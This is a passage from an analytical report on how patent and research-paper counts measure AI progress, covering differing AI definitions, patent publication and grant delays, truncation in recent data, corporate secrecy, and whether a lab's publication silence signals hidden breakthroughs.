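| IFI CLAIMS | 2025 | 209,518 | Applications worldwide |
| WIPO | 2025 | Over 435,000 | Patent families, by first publication |
| Fang and colleagues | 2023 | 231,499 | US and Chinese grants |

Stanford HAI counts patent grants in PATSTAT, the European Patent Office's worldwide database. IFI CLAIMS uses its own database, defines generative AI and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) by a list of keywords and codes, and offers details of its method on request. WIPO counts a patent family in the year its first document appears, even if no office ever grants a patent on it, which is why its figure is far above the two counts of grants.

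WIPO counts twice as many AI patent families as IFI CLAIMS counts AI applications, even though WIPO's data come partly from IFI CLAIMS. One family can contain several applications, so the count of families should normally be smaller. Timing may account for some of the gap. If IFI CLAIMS counts by filing date, many of the 2025 applications were still confidential when it published. But generative AI makes up 8.7 percent of WIPO's AI families and 23 percent of IFI CLAIMS's AI applications. Timing could hardly produce a difference that large, so the two organisations probably define AI, generative AI or both differently.

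People tend to drop these definitions when they repeat the numbers. Axios reported that generative AI made up 16 percent of AI patents globally and agentic AI 15 percent. In IFI CLAIMS's full report, those are the shares of US applications, and the worldwide shares are 23 and 9 percent. The press release had left out the words "U.S. applications".

Other sources use different units. Our World in Data's *Artificial intelligence patent applications* (2026) draws on a dataset from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The dataset includes patent families whose applications are all still pending, and it has a little over 360,000 families in total, fewer than WIPO finds in 2025 alone. NCSES uses filters that CSET publishes but counts only families with at least one granted patent.

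An analyst who carelessly combined totals from different sources could find very different trends. Comparing Stanford HAI's total for 2024 with IFI CLAIMS's total for 2025 would show AI patenting falling by 18 percent. Using WIPO's total for 2025 instead would show it more than tripling.

Even a correctly classified AI patent may have little to do with what the best systems can do. Stanford HAI's examples of AI patents include a program that assigns computing resources to the services in a cluster, a tool that maps which infrastructure a natural hazard threatens, and a headset display. Denmark's AI patents are concentrated in energy and wind power. A count that includes such patents partly measures the adoption of AI.

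### Which papers are AI papers?

Stanford HAI counted about 258,000 AI papers for 2024 in OpenAlex, an open database of research publications. A program compares each paper's title and abstract with a list of 15,000 computer science topics. It looks for exact matches, then for words with related meanings, and then removes results that don't fit. By this method, 40.9 percent of computer science papers in the database are about AI.

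The count covers only English-language papers in computer science. It therefore misses papers in Chinese, and it may miss a paper on predicting protein structures if the database files it under biology. For its science chapter, Stanford HAI instead searches another database, Web of Science, for seven terms, including "deep learning" and "generative AI", in fields such as chemistry and medicine. It counts only journal articles. The report therefore uses two definitions of an AI paper, and adding the results together or comparing their growth without allowing for that would be misleading.

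Percentages by topic need the same care. About 196,000 of the 258,000 AI papers from 2024, or 76 percent, have the machine learning label. Stanford HAI gives machine learning as 37 percent of AI research that year because it calculates the share of all labels, and a paper can have several.

The largest gap in the paper data concerns countries. OpenAlex works out a paper's country from its authors' institutions, and often that information is missing or incomplete. In 2024, Stanford HAI attributes 17.8 percent of AI papers to China and 7.3 percent to the United States, while 39.3 percent have no known country. Leaving out the unknown papers gives:

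known share = 100 − 39.25 = 60.75 percent

China = 17.76 / 60.75 ≈ 29 percent

United States = 7.29 / 60.75 ≈ 12 percent

These are better estimates of each country's share only if the papers with no known country are split among countries in the same proportions as the rest. If none of them were Chinese, China's share would be 17.8 percent, and if all of them were, it would be 57 percent. The ranking is more certain than the shares, because the United States would match China only if its share of the unknown papers were about 27 percentage points larger than China's.

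Missing data can also create a false trend. Stanford HAI reports that the US share of papers fell by 3 percentage points in 2024, a year in which the unknown share jumped, probably because the database's coverage changed. If the unknown share had been 20 percent the year before (an invented figure) and the United States had written 12 percent of the known papers in both years, its published share would have dropped from 9.6 to 7.3 percent with no change in American research. The same chapter leaves out papers with unknown affiliations when it compares universities with companies, so its figures by sector and by country have different denominators.

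### What a forecaster should do

A forecaster should choose one definition before looking at the results, write it down and keep to it. The definition should cover the rule for deciding what is AI, the unit (applications, grants or families), the date used to assign a document to a year, and the version of the database. The version matters because databases change. Stanford HAI's figure for 2010 was 3,833 patents in its 2025 report and 3,866 in the next one. That revision is small, but others might not be.

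She should then repeat the analysis with a different kind of rule. Two keyword lists are a weak check on each other because both miss patents that use unusual words, so it is better to compare a keyword list with a citation rule, which is likely to make different mistakes. If growth in AI patents speeds up under one rule and slows down under the other, as it did in the Oxford data, she doesn't know which is true and should not base a forecast on either. For papers, she should recalculate country shares without those whose country is unknown and check whether any trend remains.

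A fixed definition of AI becomes outdated as the field's vocabulary changes. A keyword list from 2015 would miss many of today's patents, but adding new terms each year could raise the total just because the list is longer. The safest approach is to count patents from the same past years with both the old and new lists. If both counts rise, the increase is probably real. If only the new one does, someone should read a sample of the extra patents to see whether inventors are doing something new or describing the same work in newer words.

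## How long does new work take to show up in the counts?

Even with a good definition of an AI patent, a forecaster can count only patents that are public, and a new invention goes through several delays before it appears in a published total. The transformer, the neural network design behind ChatGPT and almost all other current large language models, shows how long those delays can be.

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, mainly at Google, introduced the transformer in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). Most leading translation systems at the time were recurrent neural networks, which process a sentence one word at a time. A transformer compares all the words with one another at once, so developers can spread the work over many chips and train it much faster.

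### From Google's filing to ChatGPT

Google filed a US provisional patent application on 23 May 2017, 20 days before its researchers posted their preprint on 12 June. A provisional application secures an early filing date. The patent office neither examines nor publishes it, and the applicant has 12 months to follow it with a full application. Companies that want both a paper and a patent usually file before they publish, because in most countries inventors can't patent an invention they have already published.

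The preprint described the transformer's design and reported that it beat every earlier system on an English-to-German test, scoring 28.4 on BLEU, a measure of how closely a machine translation matches human ones. Google announced the design on its research blog on 31 August, in Uszkoreit's *Transformer* (2017), and the team presented the paper at the NeurIPS conference in December.

The patent documents took much longer to appear. The second US patent on the transformer, Shazeer, Gomez and colleagues' *Attention-Based Sequence Transduction Neural Networks* (2020), shows that Google filed an international application on 23 May 2018, the last day of the 12 months allowed after its first filing, and a regular US application on 28 June. An international application keeps open the option of patents in many countries. The Canadian record of the invention, Shazeer, Gomez and colleagues' *Patent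 3144674 Summary* (2023), shows that the public could first inspect it on 29 November 2018, 18 months and six days after the first filing. Patent Leaderboard's *Ashish Teku Vaswani*, a list of one inventor's patents, dates the first US grant to 22 October 2019.

| Date | Event | Months after first filing |
|---|---|---|
| 23 May 2017 | Google files the provisional application | 0 |
| 12 June 2017 | Preprint | 1 |
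| December 2017 | Conference paper | 6 |
| June 2018 | OpenAI releases its first GPT model | 13 |
| October 2018 | Google releases the language model BERT | 17 |
| 29 November 2018 | The patent application becomes public | 18 |
| 22 October 2019 | First US patent | 29 |
| October 2019 | Google starts using BERT in its search engine | 29 |
| 21 July 2020 | Second US patent | 38 |
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | 66 |
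| 10 October 2023 | Canadian patent | 77 |

GPT and BERT, both transformers, were released before Google's patent application on the transformer became public. The preprint, "Attention Is All You Need", had appeared a year before GPT. The application became public four years before ChatGPT, but in a patent count it was one document among thousands.

The invention's year also depends on which date a statistician uses. It is 2017 by first application (the rule behind the figures on Our World in Data), 2018 by first publication (WIPO's rule), and 2019 by first grant. Someone who counts every grant would count the invention again in 2020 and 2023.

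### How long patent offices take now

The first US grant came about 16 months after Google's regular application, which would be quick today. John A. Squires, the director of the US Patent and Trademark Office, told Congress that applicants were waiting an average of 22.2 months for an examiner's first response and 27.9 months for a final decision (*Statement of John A. Squires*, 2026).

The wait is often longer than these averages. USPTO's *Patents data at a glance* measures them from the regular filing, so they leave out any provisional year. The traditional average for final decisions also leaves out applications whose owners asked for further examination. An inventor who starts with a provisional application and uses the full 12 months now waits about 40 months from first filing to decision.

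The delay also changes over time. In *Written Testimony of David J. Kappos* (2026), the former patent office director put the average wait for a first response at 28.0 months in fiscal year 2011, 14.7 in 2019, 22.6 in 2025 and 20.8 over the first ten months of fiscal 2026. But the average wait for a final decision was 11 percent longer in August 2026 than in January 2025, according to *U.S. Patent and Trademark Office* (2026) by GAO, Congress's audit agency. Squires gave 26.2 months for January 2025, so the wait in August 2026 would be about 29 months if both used the same measure.

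Part of that increase comes from how the office calculates the average, which covers only the applications it has just finished. Since 2025 it has pushed examiners towards the 80,000 oldest cases in its queue, and each old case they finish raises the average, even if new applicants wait no longer than before. This will probably affect the patent counts too, because a grant in 2026 is more likely than usual to protect an old invention. The office also cut its backlog of unexamined applications from about 838,000 in January 2025 to 756,000 in August 2026, which adds grants even if there is no new inventing.

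China's patent office cut its average review time for an invention patent from 20 months at the end of 2020 to 15, according to China Daily's *China Reports Rise in Patents and Stronger IP Enforcement* (2026). An office that makes this cut over five years gets through 65 months' worth of applications in 60 months. If filings had been steady, this alone would have added about 8 percent to its grants over the period, with a larger increase in some years if most of the change came in one or two of them. The Chinese and American averages may not start at the same stage, so the gap between them is approximate.

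Applicants can also change the publication lag. The American and Chinese offices both publish an application early if the applicant asks. Chinese applicants have an extra reason to ask, because their office starts its full examination only after publication. In the United States, an applicant who does not file abroad can instead ask to keep the application secret until the patent is granted. If early publication is more common in China, the most recent years on a chart of applications will fill in sooner for China than for the United States, and China's lead will look bigger than it is.

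### First citations

Weighting patents by citations adds a further delay. Stanford HAI finds that most AI patents receive their first forward citation within two to three years of publication. A patent with the same filing and publication dates as Google's transformer patent would typically have received its first citation between late 2020 and late 2021, three and a half to four and a half years after filing.

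Citations from papers come sooner, and in AI they often matter more. The second transformer patent cites about 30 papers, many of them preprints, but only one earlier patent document, Google's own 2018 application. Looking only at its citations to patents would miss almost all of the work it was built on.

Stanford HAI estimates that 19 percent of US AI patents remain uncited, compared with 32 percent of Japanese, 35 percent of European, 42 percent of South Korean and 44 percent of Chinese ones. Differences in patent age probably do not explain the gap, because Stanford HAI compares patents of the same age, plotting the chance that a patent is still uncited at each age from publication up to ten years. A comparison that ignored age would put Chinese patents at a disadvantage, since they are younger on average and have had less time to attract citations. China's share of the world's AI patents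 has grown from under 20 percent to 74 percent in about a decade.

Citation habits may explain more of the gap. Inventors and examiners in every country mostly cite patents from their own country, and patent offices have different customs for listing references. The gap is some evidence that the average American patent is more influential, but it doesn't measure how much better American AI research is.

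Citation habits can also change. In July 2025 the US patent office began requiring examiners to use its AI search tools on every application, and Squires reports that foreign documents now appear more often among the references. Chinese patents may therefore receive more American citations over the next few years without becoming more important.

### How a growing field can seem to shrink

Truncation, the undercount of recent patents and citations, is easy to underestimate because it appears on a chart as a downward bend at the end of the line rather than a gap.

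Suppose inventors file 1,000 AI applications in 2021 and 25 percent more each year after that, spread evenly over the year. One applicant in five asks for early publication and gets it at once, and the other applications become public after exactly 18 months. At the end of 2025, an analyst counts the public applications by filing year:

| Filing year | Applications filed | Public at the end of 2025 | Share public |
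|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 100% |
| 2022 | 1,250 | 1,250 | 100% |
| 2023 | 1,563 | 1,563 | 100% |
| 2024 | 1,953 | 1,172 | 60% |
| 2025 | 2,441 | 488 | 20% |

The field grew every year, but the analyst's chart shows a fall of 25 percent in 2024 and another of 58 percent in 2025.

The simplest remedy is to leave out the incomplete years. Our World in Data does this, and so did Trajtenberg in his study of CT scanners. To keep them, the analyst can use older years to find out what share of applications is normally public at each age, then scale up:

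estimated filings = public filings / share normally public by that age

For 2025 this gives 488 / 0.20 = 2,440, which is almost exactly right. But the correction works only if the share of applicants who ask for early publication stays the same. If that share had risen to 25 percent in 2025, 610 applications would have been public. Dividing by the old 20 percent would give 3,050, and the analyst would report growth of 56 percent instead of 25. The correction is least reliable for the newest year, the year forecasters most want to know about.

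Citations have the same problem over a longer period. Suppose that a typical patent receives 15 percent of its eventual citations within two years and 60 percent within five, and that patents from the start of 2021 will eventually receive 10 citations each and those from the start of 2024 will receive 20. At the end of 2025, the older patents have six citations each and the newer ones three, so the more influential group looks half as influential. The usual solution is to count citations only within a fixed window, such as each patent's first two years. The older patents received 1.5 citations each in that window, so the newer ones are ahead by two to one. Hall, Jaffe and Trajtenberg, in their work on the market value of firms, instead estimated how citations normally build up with age and used that to scale up the counts for recent patents.

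Some measures of patent quality are also incomplete for recent years. Analysts often treat a patent family with filings in several countries as more valuable, since each filing costs money. Only about 9 percent of the generative AI families published in 2025 had been published in two or more jurisdictions. WIPO notes that applicants often file at home first and abroad later, so that share should rise as the families get older.

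Even the count of notable AI models for a given year can grow later, because Epoch AI keeps adding models from past years. Stanford HAI's 2025 report counted 40 notable American models for 2024. Its 2026 report counts 50 for 2025 and describes this as a decline, so the 2024 figure must have since risen above 50. Worldwide, the 2026 report shows a drop from 98 models in 2024 to 95 in 2025, which the next update could easily turn into a rise.

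Patent grants are much less prone to truncation if analysts date them by year of grant, since an office can't issue more 2023 grants in 2025. Stanford HAI's 2025 report lists 122,511 AI grants for 2023. The 2026 report lists 131,121 for 2024, up 8.2 percent, which implies about 121,200 for 2023. The newest figure in the earlier report changed by only about 1 percent. However, grants describe older inventions.

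### How old the published figures are

| Series | Newest year | Released | What the newest year covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford HAI, papers | 2024 | April 2026 | Papers from 2024 |
| Stanford HAI, patent grants | 2024 | April 2026 | For US patents, mostly filings from late 2021 to late 2022 |
| WIPO, generative AI families | 2025 | 2026 | Mostly filings from mid-2023 to mid-2024 |
| Our World in Data, patent applications | 2020 | October 2025 | Filings from 2020 |

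The third row uses the usual 18-month lag. For example, SoftBank, the Japanese technology investor, owns nearly 3,000 of the families in WIPO's data. It filed almost all of them in 2023, and they became public in 2025. For US grants, the table uses the 26-month average wait that Squires gave for January 2025. AI applications may take more or less time than the average, but the typical American patent in Stanford HAI's newest figures was probably filed before ChatGPT's release. Chinese patents take less time, so the world total for a single year combines Chinese inventions with older American ones.

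Our World in Data's series ends before the current boom in language models began. The site omits the latest years as probably incomplete because some patent offices take years to release filings. WIPO's data, extracted in March 2026, already covered all of 2025, so a database that counts by publication date doesn't have to be years behind.

If an inventor files a provisional application in December 2026 and takes the full 12 months to file the regular one, the regular application would be published in June 2028. At current speeds, the US office would decide on it around April 2030, and the first citation would typically come between mid-2030 and mid-2031. If Stanford HAI's reports keep their present delay, Stanford HAI would add the grant to its total in April 2032, more than five years after the first filing.

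### Preprints and the pace of model releases

Preprints usually appear on the server within a few days. Stanford HAI's paper count includes preprints but still ends in 2024, so most of the delay for preprints comes from databases and the yearly reporting cycle. A forecaster who wants current numbers can count new preprints on the server instead of relying on the yearly report.

Counts that are available quickly also have flaws. Conferences accounted for 36.6 percent of AI papers in 2013 and about 24 percent in 2024, but Stanford HAI warns that databases can take time to record where a preprint later appeared, so some 2024 preprints may yet be counted as conference papers. Australia had 2 of the 100 most-cited AI papers in 2023 and 14 in 2024, but Stanford HAI says that this list can shift as citations accumulate, which is a good reason to wait for the next edition when a change is that large.

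Patent delays are long compared with how often developers release models. Epoch AI lists 95 notable models for 2025. At that rate, developers would release more than 140 in the 18 months before a patent application becomes public. OpenAI, which had 19 in 2025, would release about 28. Stanford HAI reports that the world's AI computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold per year since 2022, or about sixfold every 18 months.

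Competitors can match a new capability before a patent application for it is published. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, which works through a problem step by step before answering. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a competitive reasoning model that had cost far less to train. If OpenAI had filed a patent application on the day it released o1, and had not asked for early publication, the public would have first seen the application in March 2026, 14 months after DeepSeek's release.

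## How much AI progress never appears in a patent or a paper?

OpenAI may never have filed a patent application on the training method behind o1. Companies choose not to patent many inventions, and the leading AI developers have also become less willing to publish papers. A count can still show the right trend if the missing share of inventions stays constant, but if that share grows, the count can level off or fall while progress continues.

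### Exhibits without patents

Patent records can't show how many inventions have no patent, so the economist Petra Moser used the catalogues of world's fairs instead. *Why Don't Inventors Patent?* (Moser, 2007) covers all 6,377 British and 550 American exhibits at the Crystal Palace Exhibition in London in 1851, and 292 American chemical exhibits from three later fairs. Local committees had picked the exhibits for novelty and usefulness. The British catalogue noted which exhibits had patents, and Moser searched patent records for the names of the American exhibitors.

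Only 11 percent of the British exhibits and 15 percent of the American ones had patents. *Innovation without Patents* (2012), the published version of the study, gives the same British figure. The true shares for all inventions may have been lower, because inventors who relied on secrecy had a reason to stay away. Some took part but showed only samples of what their machines made.

Better inventions were somewhat more likely to be patented, but even among British exhibits that won awards, only 16 percent were. Among all British exhibits, the patented share ranged from 5 percent in chemicals to 30 percent in manufacturing machinery. British inventors paid up to $37,000 in patent fees (in 2000 dollars) and Americans paid $618, yet inventors in both countries patented in the same industries and avoided patents in the same industries.

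Moser argues that inventors patent what rivals can easily copy and keep the rest secret. Isaac Singer needed 11 days to work out how a competitor's sewing machine functioned, while European dyers long failed to copy a red dye that took 30 secret steps to make. She tested this on chemicals, because the periodic table, published in 1869, made a rival's chemicals much easier to analyse. None of the American chemical exhibits had a patent in 1851, but 16 percent did in 1893 and 18 percent in 1915. The later samples are small (63 and 90 exhibits), so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the rise fits her explanation. It means a patent count can go up because rivals have become better at reverse-engineering products.

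### How companies rate secrecy

In 1994 the economists Wesley Cohen, Richard Nelson and John Walsh surveyed 1,478 research laboratories in American manufacturing. They asked each laboratory what share of its innovations each method of protection had effectively protected. For new products, the averages were about 53 percent for lead time (getting to market first), 51 percent for secrecy and 35 percent for patents. For new manufacturing processes, which customers never see, the averages were about 51 percent for secrecy and 23 percent for patents.

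The US Census Bureau has since put similar questions to a much wider range of companies. Mezzanotti and Simcoe's *Innovation and Appropriability* (2023) used its surveys from 2008 to 2015 and found that around 95 percent of firms considered ordinary patents unimportant. That figure includes a great many firms that do no research. Fewer than 2 percent of firms patent, but those firms do over 90 percent of private American R&D, so the share of firms without patents is a poor guide to the share of research without them.

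A newer survey avoids this problem by covering only companies that performed or paid for at least $50,000 of R&D. NCSES's *Importance of types of intellectual property protections* gives the results for 2022:

| Companies | Trade secrets "very important" | Patents "very important" |
|---|---|---|
| All companies with R&D | 45.5% | 28.1% |
| Software publishers | 45.0% | 16.2% |
| Computer systems design | 40.4% | 17.7% |
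| Pharmaceuticals | 64.7% | 59.2% |
| Finance and insurance | 80.4% | 5.9% |
| 25,000 or more employees | 66.7% | 58.3% |

Drug companies rate patents and trade secrets almost equally, because competitors can analyse a pill but a patent stops them from selling a copy. Software publishers value secrets nearly three times as often as patents. The largest companies, which include several major AI developers, value both highly, so we should expect them to patent some of their AI work and keep the rest secret.

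These surveys measure opinions, and nobody has a complete list of modern inventions like the catalogue of 1851. De Rassenfosse reviews the surveys and the historical evidence in *What Proportion of Knowledge is Patented?* and concludes that only a small fraction of patentable inventions get patents. The National Science Board's *Intellectual Property Measures in Context* (2026) also warns that patent data do not represent all inventions.

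### Why AI invites secrecy

Moser sets out the inventor's choice in a simple model. Let V be the total profit that an invention could bring, p the share that the inventor keeps with a patent, s the share that she keeps through secrecy, and C the cost of the patent. She patents if:

(p − s) × V ≥ C

A hypothetical company has two AI inventions, each worth $10 million in profit, and a patent costs $50,000. The first is a new way for users to edit text with a chatbot. Rivals can see it and copy it in a week, so the company would keep only 10 percent of the profit through secrecy but 60 percent with a patent. Patenting it would gain the company about $5 million. The second is a better way to train the model. The company would keep 50 percent of the profit through secrecy but only 20 percent with a patent, because the application would explain the method to rivals, who could then use it in secret.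 Patenting it would lose the company $3 million even if the patent were free.

A rival's training methods are hard to detect because its customers see only the model's answers. A company that suspected infringement would usually have to sue before it could see the rival's training code. OpenAI's patents fit this pattern. It held 35 patent filings worldwide as of late 2025, according to WIPO, and they cover product features such as image generation, code generation and text editing, but mostly not the design of the underlying models. Alphabet, Google's parent company, has about 30 times as many generative AI patent families as OpenAI, but Google has released only about three times as many notable models since 2014.

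WIPO infers that OpenAI relies mainly on trade secrets and speed. That is probably right, although most of the patent applications OpenAI filed in 2025 would not yet be public because of the publication lag.

Another reason for secrecy is that AI methods age quickly. A patent owner can generally sue only after the grant, which takes the US office about 28 months on average. A training trick that competitors will replace within 18 months is worthless by then, and they have been able to learn how it works from the published application.

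Legal uncertainty is a weaker reason to leave AI work unpatented than it used to be. In *Alice v. CLS Bank* (2014), the US Supreme Court made it harder to patent software. Courts ask whether a patent is directed to something ineligible, such as an abstract idea, and if so, whether it adds an inventive step. Cleary Gottlieb's *Recentive Analytics, Inc. v. Fox Corp* (2025) explains how the Federal Circuit, the appeals court for patent cases, first applied this test to machine learning in April 2025. Recentive's patents covered using machine learning to plan live events and television schedules. The court rejected patents that claim only "the application of generic machine learning to new data environments", as quoted in Winston & Strawn's *Recentive Analytics v. Fox* (2025), but said that machine learning could still lead to eligible inventions.

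Five months later the patent office went further in the inventors' favour in *Ex parte Desjardins*, a case about Google DeepMind's application to patent a method that lets a neural network learn a new task without forgetting old ones. An internal appeals board had rejected the application as abstract. In September 2025 a senior panel overruled the board for looking at the invention too generally, according to Fish & Richardson's *USPTO Adds Desjardins to MPEP Subject Matter Eligibility Guidance*. DeepMind's researchers had described the method in a preprint in December 2016, almost nine years earlier.

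In a notice on 5 December 2025, the office said it would add the decision to its manual for examiners (USPTO, 2025). Law360 (2026), a legal news service, expects the manual to treat reduced storage and simpler systems as technical improvements to machine learning. *AI Patent Eligibility Has Shifted With One Machine-Learning Case*, a patent attorney's analysis published by Bloomberg Government, puts specific improvements to AI systems "firmly within the realm of patent eligibility". The manual does not bind the courts, so a judge could still cancel such a patent. But under both the court's ruling and the new guidance, a patent on a better training method is safer than one on an ordinary model applied to a new problem. If frontier labs still don't patent their training methods, the main reason is probably that secrecy works better.

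### What the leading companies withhold

Papers have no fees or examiners, and until recently companies were keen to publish them because researchers wanted the credit. That began to change as AI products became valuable. In its March 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI gave the model's test scores but withheld its size, training data and training method, citing competition and safety. In May 2023 the Washington Post reported that Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, had told staff that the company would publish papers only after turning the work into products.

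In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had introduced a stricter review and a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, citing seven current and former research scientists. One researcher said they could not imagine the company publishing the transformer papers today. Google DeepMind still published hundreds of papers a year, so it would be hard to tell from its publication count what it had held back.

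Companies produced fewer of the most-cited AI papers as they came to dominate model development. Of the 100 most-cited AI papers that Stanford HAI lists for each year, companies produced 17 from 2021, 19 from 2022 and six from 2024. In 2025, they made 87 of the 95 notable models, or 91.6 percent, while universities on their own made one.

The fall from 19 to six probably exaggerates the retreat. The six apparently exclude papers that companies wrote with universities, since Google alone had authors on seven of the top 100 in 2024 and Microsoft on five. If companies now do more of their open research with university partners, part of the fall comes from those papers being counted in a different category. The 2024 list may also change as citations accumulate. Companies still account for 11.5 percent of the AI papers from 2024 whose authors' sector is known.

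Developers now disclose less about their models than they did in 2020. That year, about as many notable models came with open training code as without it. In 2025, 80 of 95 came without it, and only four had code that was fully open source. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have also stopped disclosing the number of parameters (the values a model learns in training) for several of their largest models.

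The largest reported parameter counts have stayed near one trillion for three years, mostly because some companies stopped reporting theirs. A chart of these counts makes it look as if models have stopped growing. But researchers can estimate a model's training computation from its hardware, even if the developer reveals nothing, and these estimates have kept rising.

### Models that stay inside

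A company can also keep the model itself private. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. When it launched ChatGPT with an older model in November 2022, it had already had the much stronger one for three months. In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a gold-medal score. It said it would not release a model that strong for months, and it published the proofs without a paper explaining how it had trained the model.

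Epoch AI's list includes some models that only their developers or chosen partners can use, but it can't include a model that nobody outside its developer has heard of. Patent and publication counts can be compared with either the best public model or the best model in existence. Suppose a company files a patent application in January, finishes a model in June and releases it the following January. The filing comes 12 months before the model's release but five months before its completion. Researchers who measure capability by release dates will therefore overstate how far patents lead capability.

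Governments can impose secrecy too. The US patent office can order an inventor to keep an application secret for reasons such as national security. According to the National Science Board, about 6,500 of these orders were in force at the end of fiscal year 2024. This total doesn't separate out the orders that concern AI.

### How secrets get out

Secrecy in AI seldom lasts long. OpenAI hid the full reasoning of o1 from its users, partly to keep rivals from copying it. Four months later, DeepSeek released a reasoning model, R1, with a report that explained how it worked. DeepSeek had rewarded the model for answers a computer program could check, such as solutions to mathematics problems. The report also described approaches that had failed. Within days, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley had reproduced the basic effect in a small model on a number puzzle for less than $30.

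DeepSeek, a Chinese company, published the general method behind OpenAI's advance within months, which is good evidence against the view that the most important work stays hidden permanently. A worldwide count of papers would record the advance four months late, but a ranking of companies by papers would wrongly credit it to DeepSeek instead of OpenAI.

DeepSeek published its model's weights (the learned parameters) and a detailed report, but not its training data. The non-profit Allen Institute for AI releases its data and code as well. Its OLMo 3.1 Think 32B has nearly 90 times fewer parameters than xAI's Grok 4, yet Stanford HAI finds that it achieves comparable results on several benchmarks. Published methods can therefore produce strong models, although matching a model on some benchmarks is easier than matching it on everything.

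Information also leaks. Researchers change employers often, and California, where many of them work, does not enforce contracts that stop employees from joining a competitor. In July 2023 the research firm SemiAnalysis published what it said were GPT-4's size and design, which OpenAI had refused to disclose four months earlier. OpenAI never confirmed the figures. Leaks like this may inform competitors, but patent and publication counts don't include them.

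The details that stay hidden longest are probably which data to remove, which settings to use, and what to do when a training run goes wrong. A competitor who knows that a method works, and roughly how, still has to rediscover these details. They may account for much of the difference between a good model and the best one, but nobody outside AI companies can measure how much.

### The missing papers on fission

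If companies stop publishing because they have found something important, the gap in publications might be a warning. Georgy Flyorov, a Soviet physicist serving as an air force lieutenant, took such a gap as a warning early in 1942. He had visited the university library in Voronezh to check foreign physics journals for responses to a discovery he and Konstantin Petrzhak had made two years earlier, that uranium atoms sometimes split on their own.

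Flyorov found no response, and he noticed that the leading American physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, the splitting of atoms. Scientists had discovered fission only at the end of 1938, and a review from January 1940 already covered about a hundred papers on it. Flyorov concluded that the Americans had made the research secret because they were working on a bomb. In April 1942 he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet bomb project.

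He was right, as American physicists and journal editors had agreed in 1940 to hold back papers on fission. His letter was not the only reason for the Soviet project, since Soviet spies had already obtained British reports on the subject, and historians disagree about how much the letter mattered. But his inference was remarkably good, and the first atomic test came 39 months after he wrote.

The field had been extremely active, so he could be sure that the lack of papers was not chance. Physicists normally published everything they could, so silence was rare without a special reason. Because the war had moved many of them to other work, such as radar, a general decline in physics papers would have meant little, but he was looking at one subject and at particular people.

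He could learn from the silence what the Americans thought was important, but much less about what they could do. In April 1942 they had no bomb and had not yet achieved a nuclear chain reaction.

### Would silence work as a warning for AI?

A gap in publishing has one advantage over a patent count, which is speed. Suppose a team at an AI company posts an average of one preprint a month on a subject, with random timing. The chance that it posts none for three months by luck is:

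e^(−3) ≈ 5 percent

After three months, an observer would have fair reason to think something had changed, long before a patent application could appear. For a team that posts four papers a year, the observer would have to wait nine months.

Ruling out luck is the easy part, because a company can fall silent for many reasons. Suppose that in any given year there is a 10 percent chance that the team makes a major breakthrough, and that it stops publishing in 60 percent of those cases. How much the silence means then depends on how often teams go quiet without a breakthrough:

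| Chance of silence without a breakthrough | Chance of a breakthrough, given silence |
|---|---|
| 2% | 77% |
| 20% | 25% |
| 60% | 10% |

In the top row, teams are rarely silent, as was true of physicists before the war, so silence is strong evidence of a breakthrough. In the bottom row, a team is equally likely to be silent whether or not it has made a breakthrough, so its silence isn't evidence either way. Frontier labs have moved some way down this table since 2022. A company's silence may be informative only while it is first becoming secretive, and most of these labs are already past that stage.

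OpenAI's work on reasoning shows how hard it is to infer hidden progress from a gap in publications. In May 2023 its researchers published *Let's Verify Step by Step*, about training models by checking each step of their reasoning. The company then published little on how it trained models to reason until it released o1 in September 2024. Someone watching this subject could have become suspicious a year in advance, but the gap stands out only in hindsight because OpenAI had also stopped explaining how it trained its other main models. A leak gave a clearer hint in November 2023, when Reuters reported on an internal project called Q*, which some staff thought might be a breakthrough.

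Treating a company's silence as a sign of hidden progress would produce many false alarms. A new six-month embargo like Google DeepMind's causes a six-month gap even if nothing else changes, after which papers appear at the old rate. Copyright lawsuits give a company reason to stop describing its training data whether or not the data have improved. When a group of researchers leaves to found a start-up, their old employer publishes fewer papers. If a database loses authors' affiliations, as OpenAlex seems to have done for many papers in 2024, a company's papers disappear from its total even though anyone can read them. Researchers also often stop writing about an idea because it didn't work.

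When a company publishes fewer papers on a subject, an observer can check whether it has cut back on publishing generally by comparing that subject with the rest of its research. Suppose a company publishes 12 papers on a subject one year and one the next, while its papers on everything else fall from 40 to 20. A general clampdown would have halved the 12 to six. With six expected, the chance of seeing one or none is about 2 percent, so the company has probably treated this subject differently.

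That still leaves two explanations, that the idea failed or that it worked too well to share. The authors' later work can help tell them apart. If the idea failed, they will probably publish on something else. If they are still at the company but have stopped publishing altogether, as the American physicists did in 1942, the second explanation becomes more likely. She should choose the subjects and names before she looks, because a large company has hundreds of teams and a few of them will stop publishing in any year.

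## What raises the counts without raising capability?

Some practices raise the counts, even as secrecy keeps inventions out of them. Companies collect patents to bargain with, governments have paid people to file them, and universities reward staff who publish a lot. AI systems have also made papers and patent applications much easier to write, so progress in AI now raises the totals directly.

### Patents as bargaining chips

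A company can't use its own patented invention without permission if someone else's patent covers part of it. This is seldom a problem for drug makers, because a few patents can cover a pill. But a computer chip can involve hundreds or thousands of patentable ideas, many of which belong to other companies. *Navigating the Patent Thicket* (Shapiro, 2001) explains why these overlapping rights, known as a "patent thicket", are bad for almost everyone.

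Suppose a device needs two patents with different owners. It costs nothing to make, and at a price of p dollars customers buy 120 − p thousand of them. If the owners set one royalty together, their best choice is $60, which sells 60,000 devices and earns them $3.6 million. If they set royalties separately, each does best by charging $40 when the other charges $40. The device then costs $80, only 40,000 sell, and the owners together earn $3.2 million. Customers pay more and the owners earn less because each owner ignores the sales that the other loses because of its royalty.

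The problem is worse when a patent appears after the factory is running. A manufacturer that learns of a patent early can often design around it, but once production has started, the patent owner can threaten to have a court stop it and demand far more than the invention was worth at the design stage, which economists call holdup.

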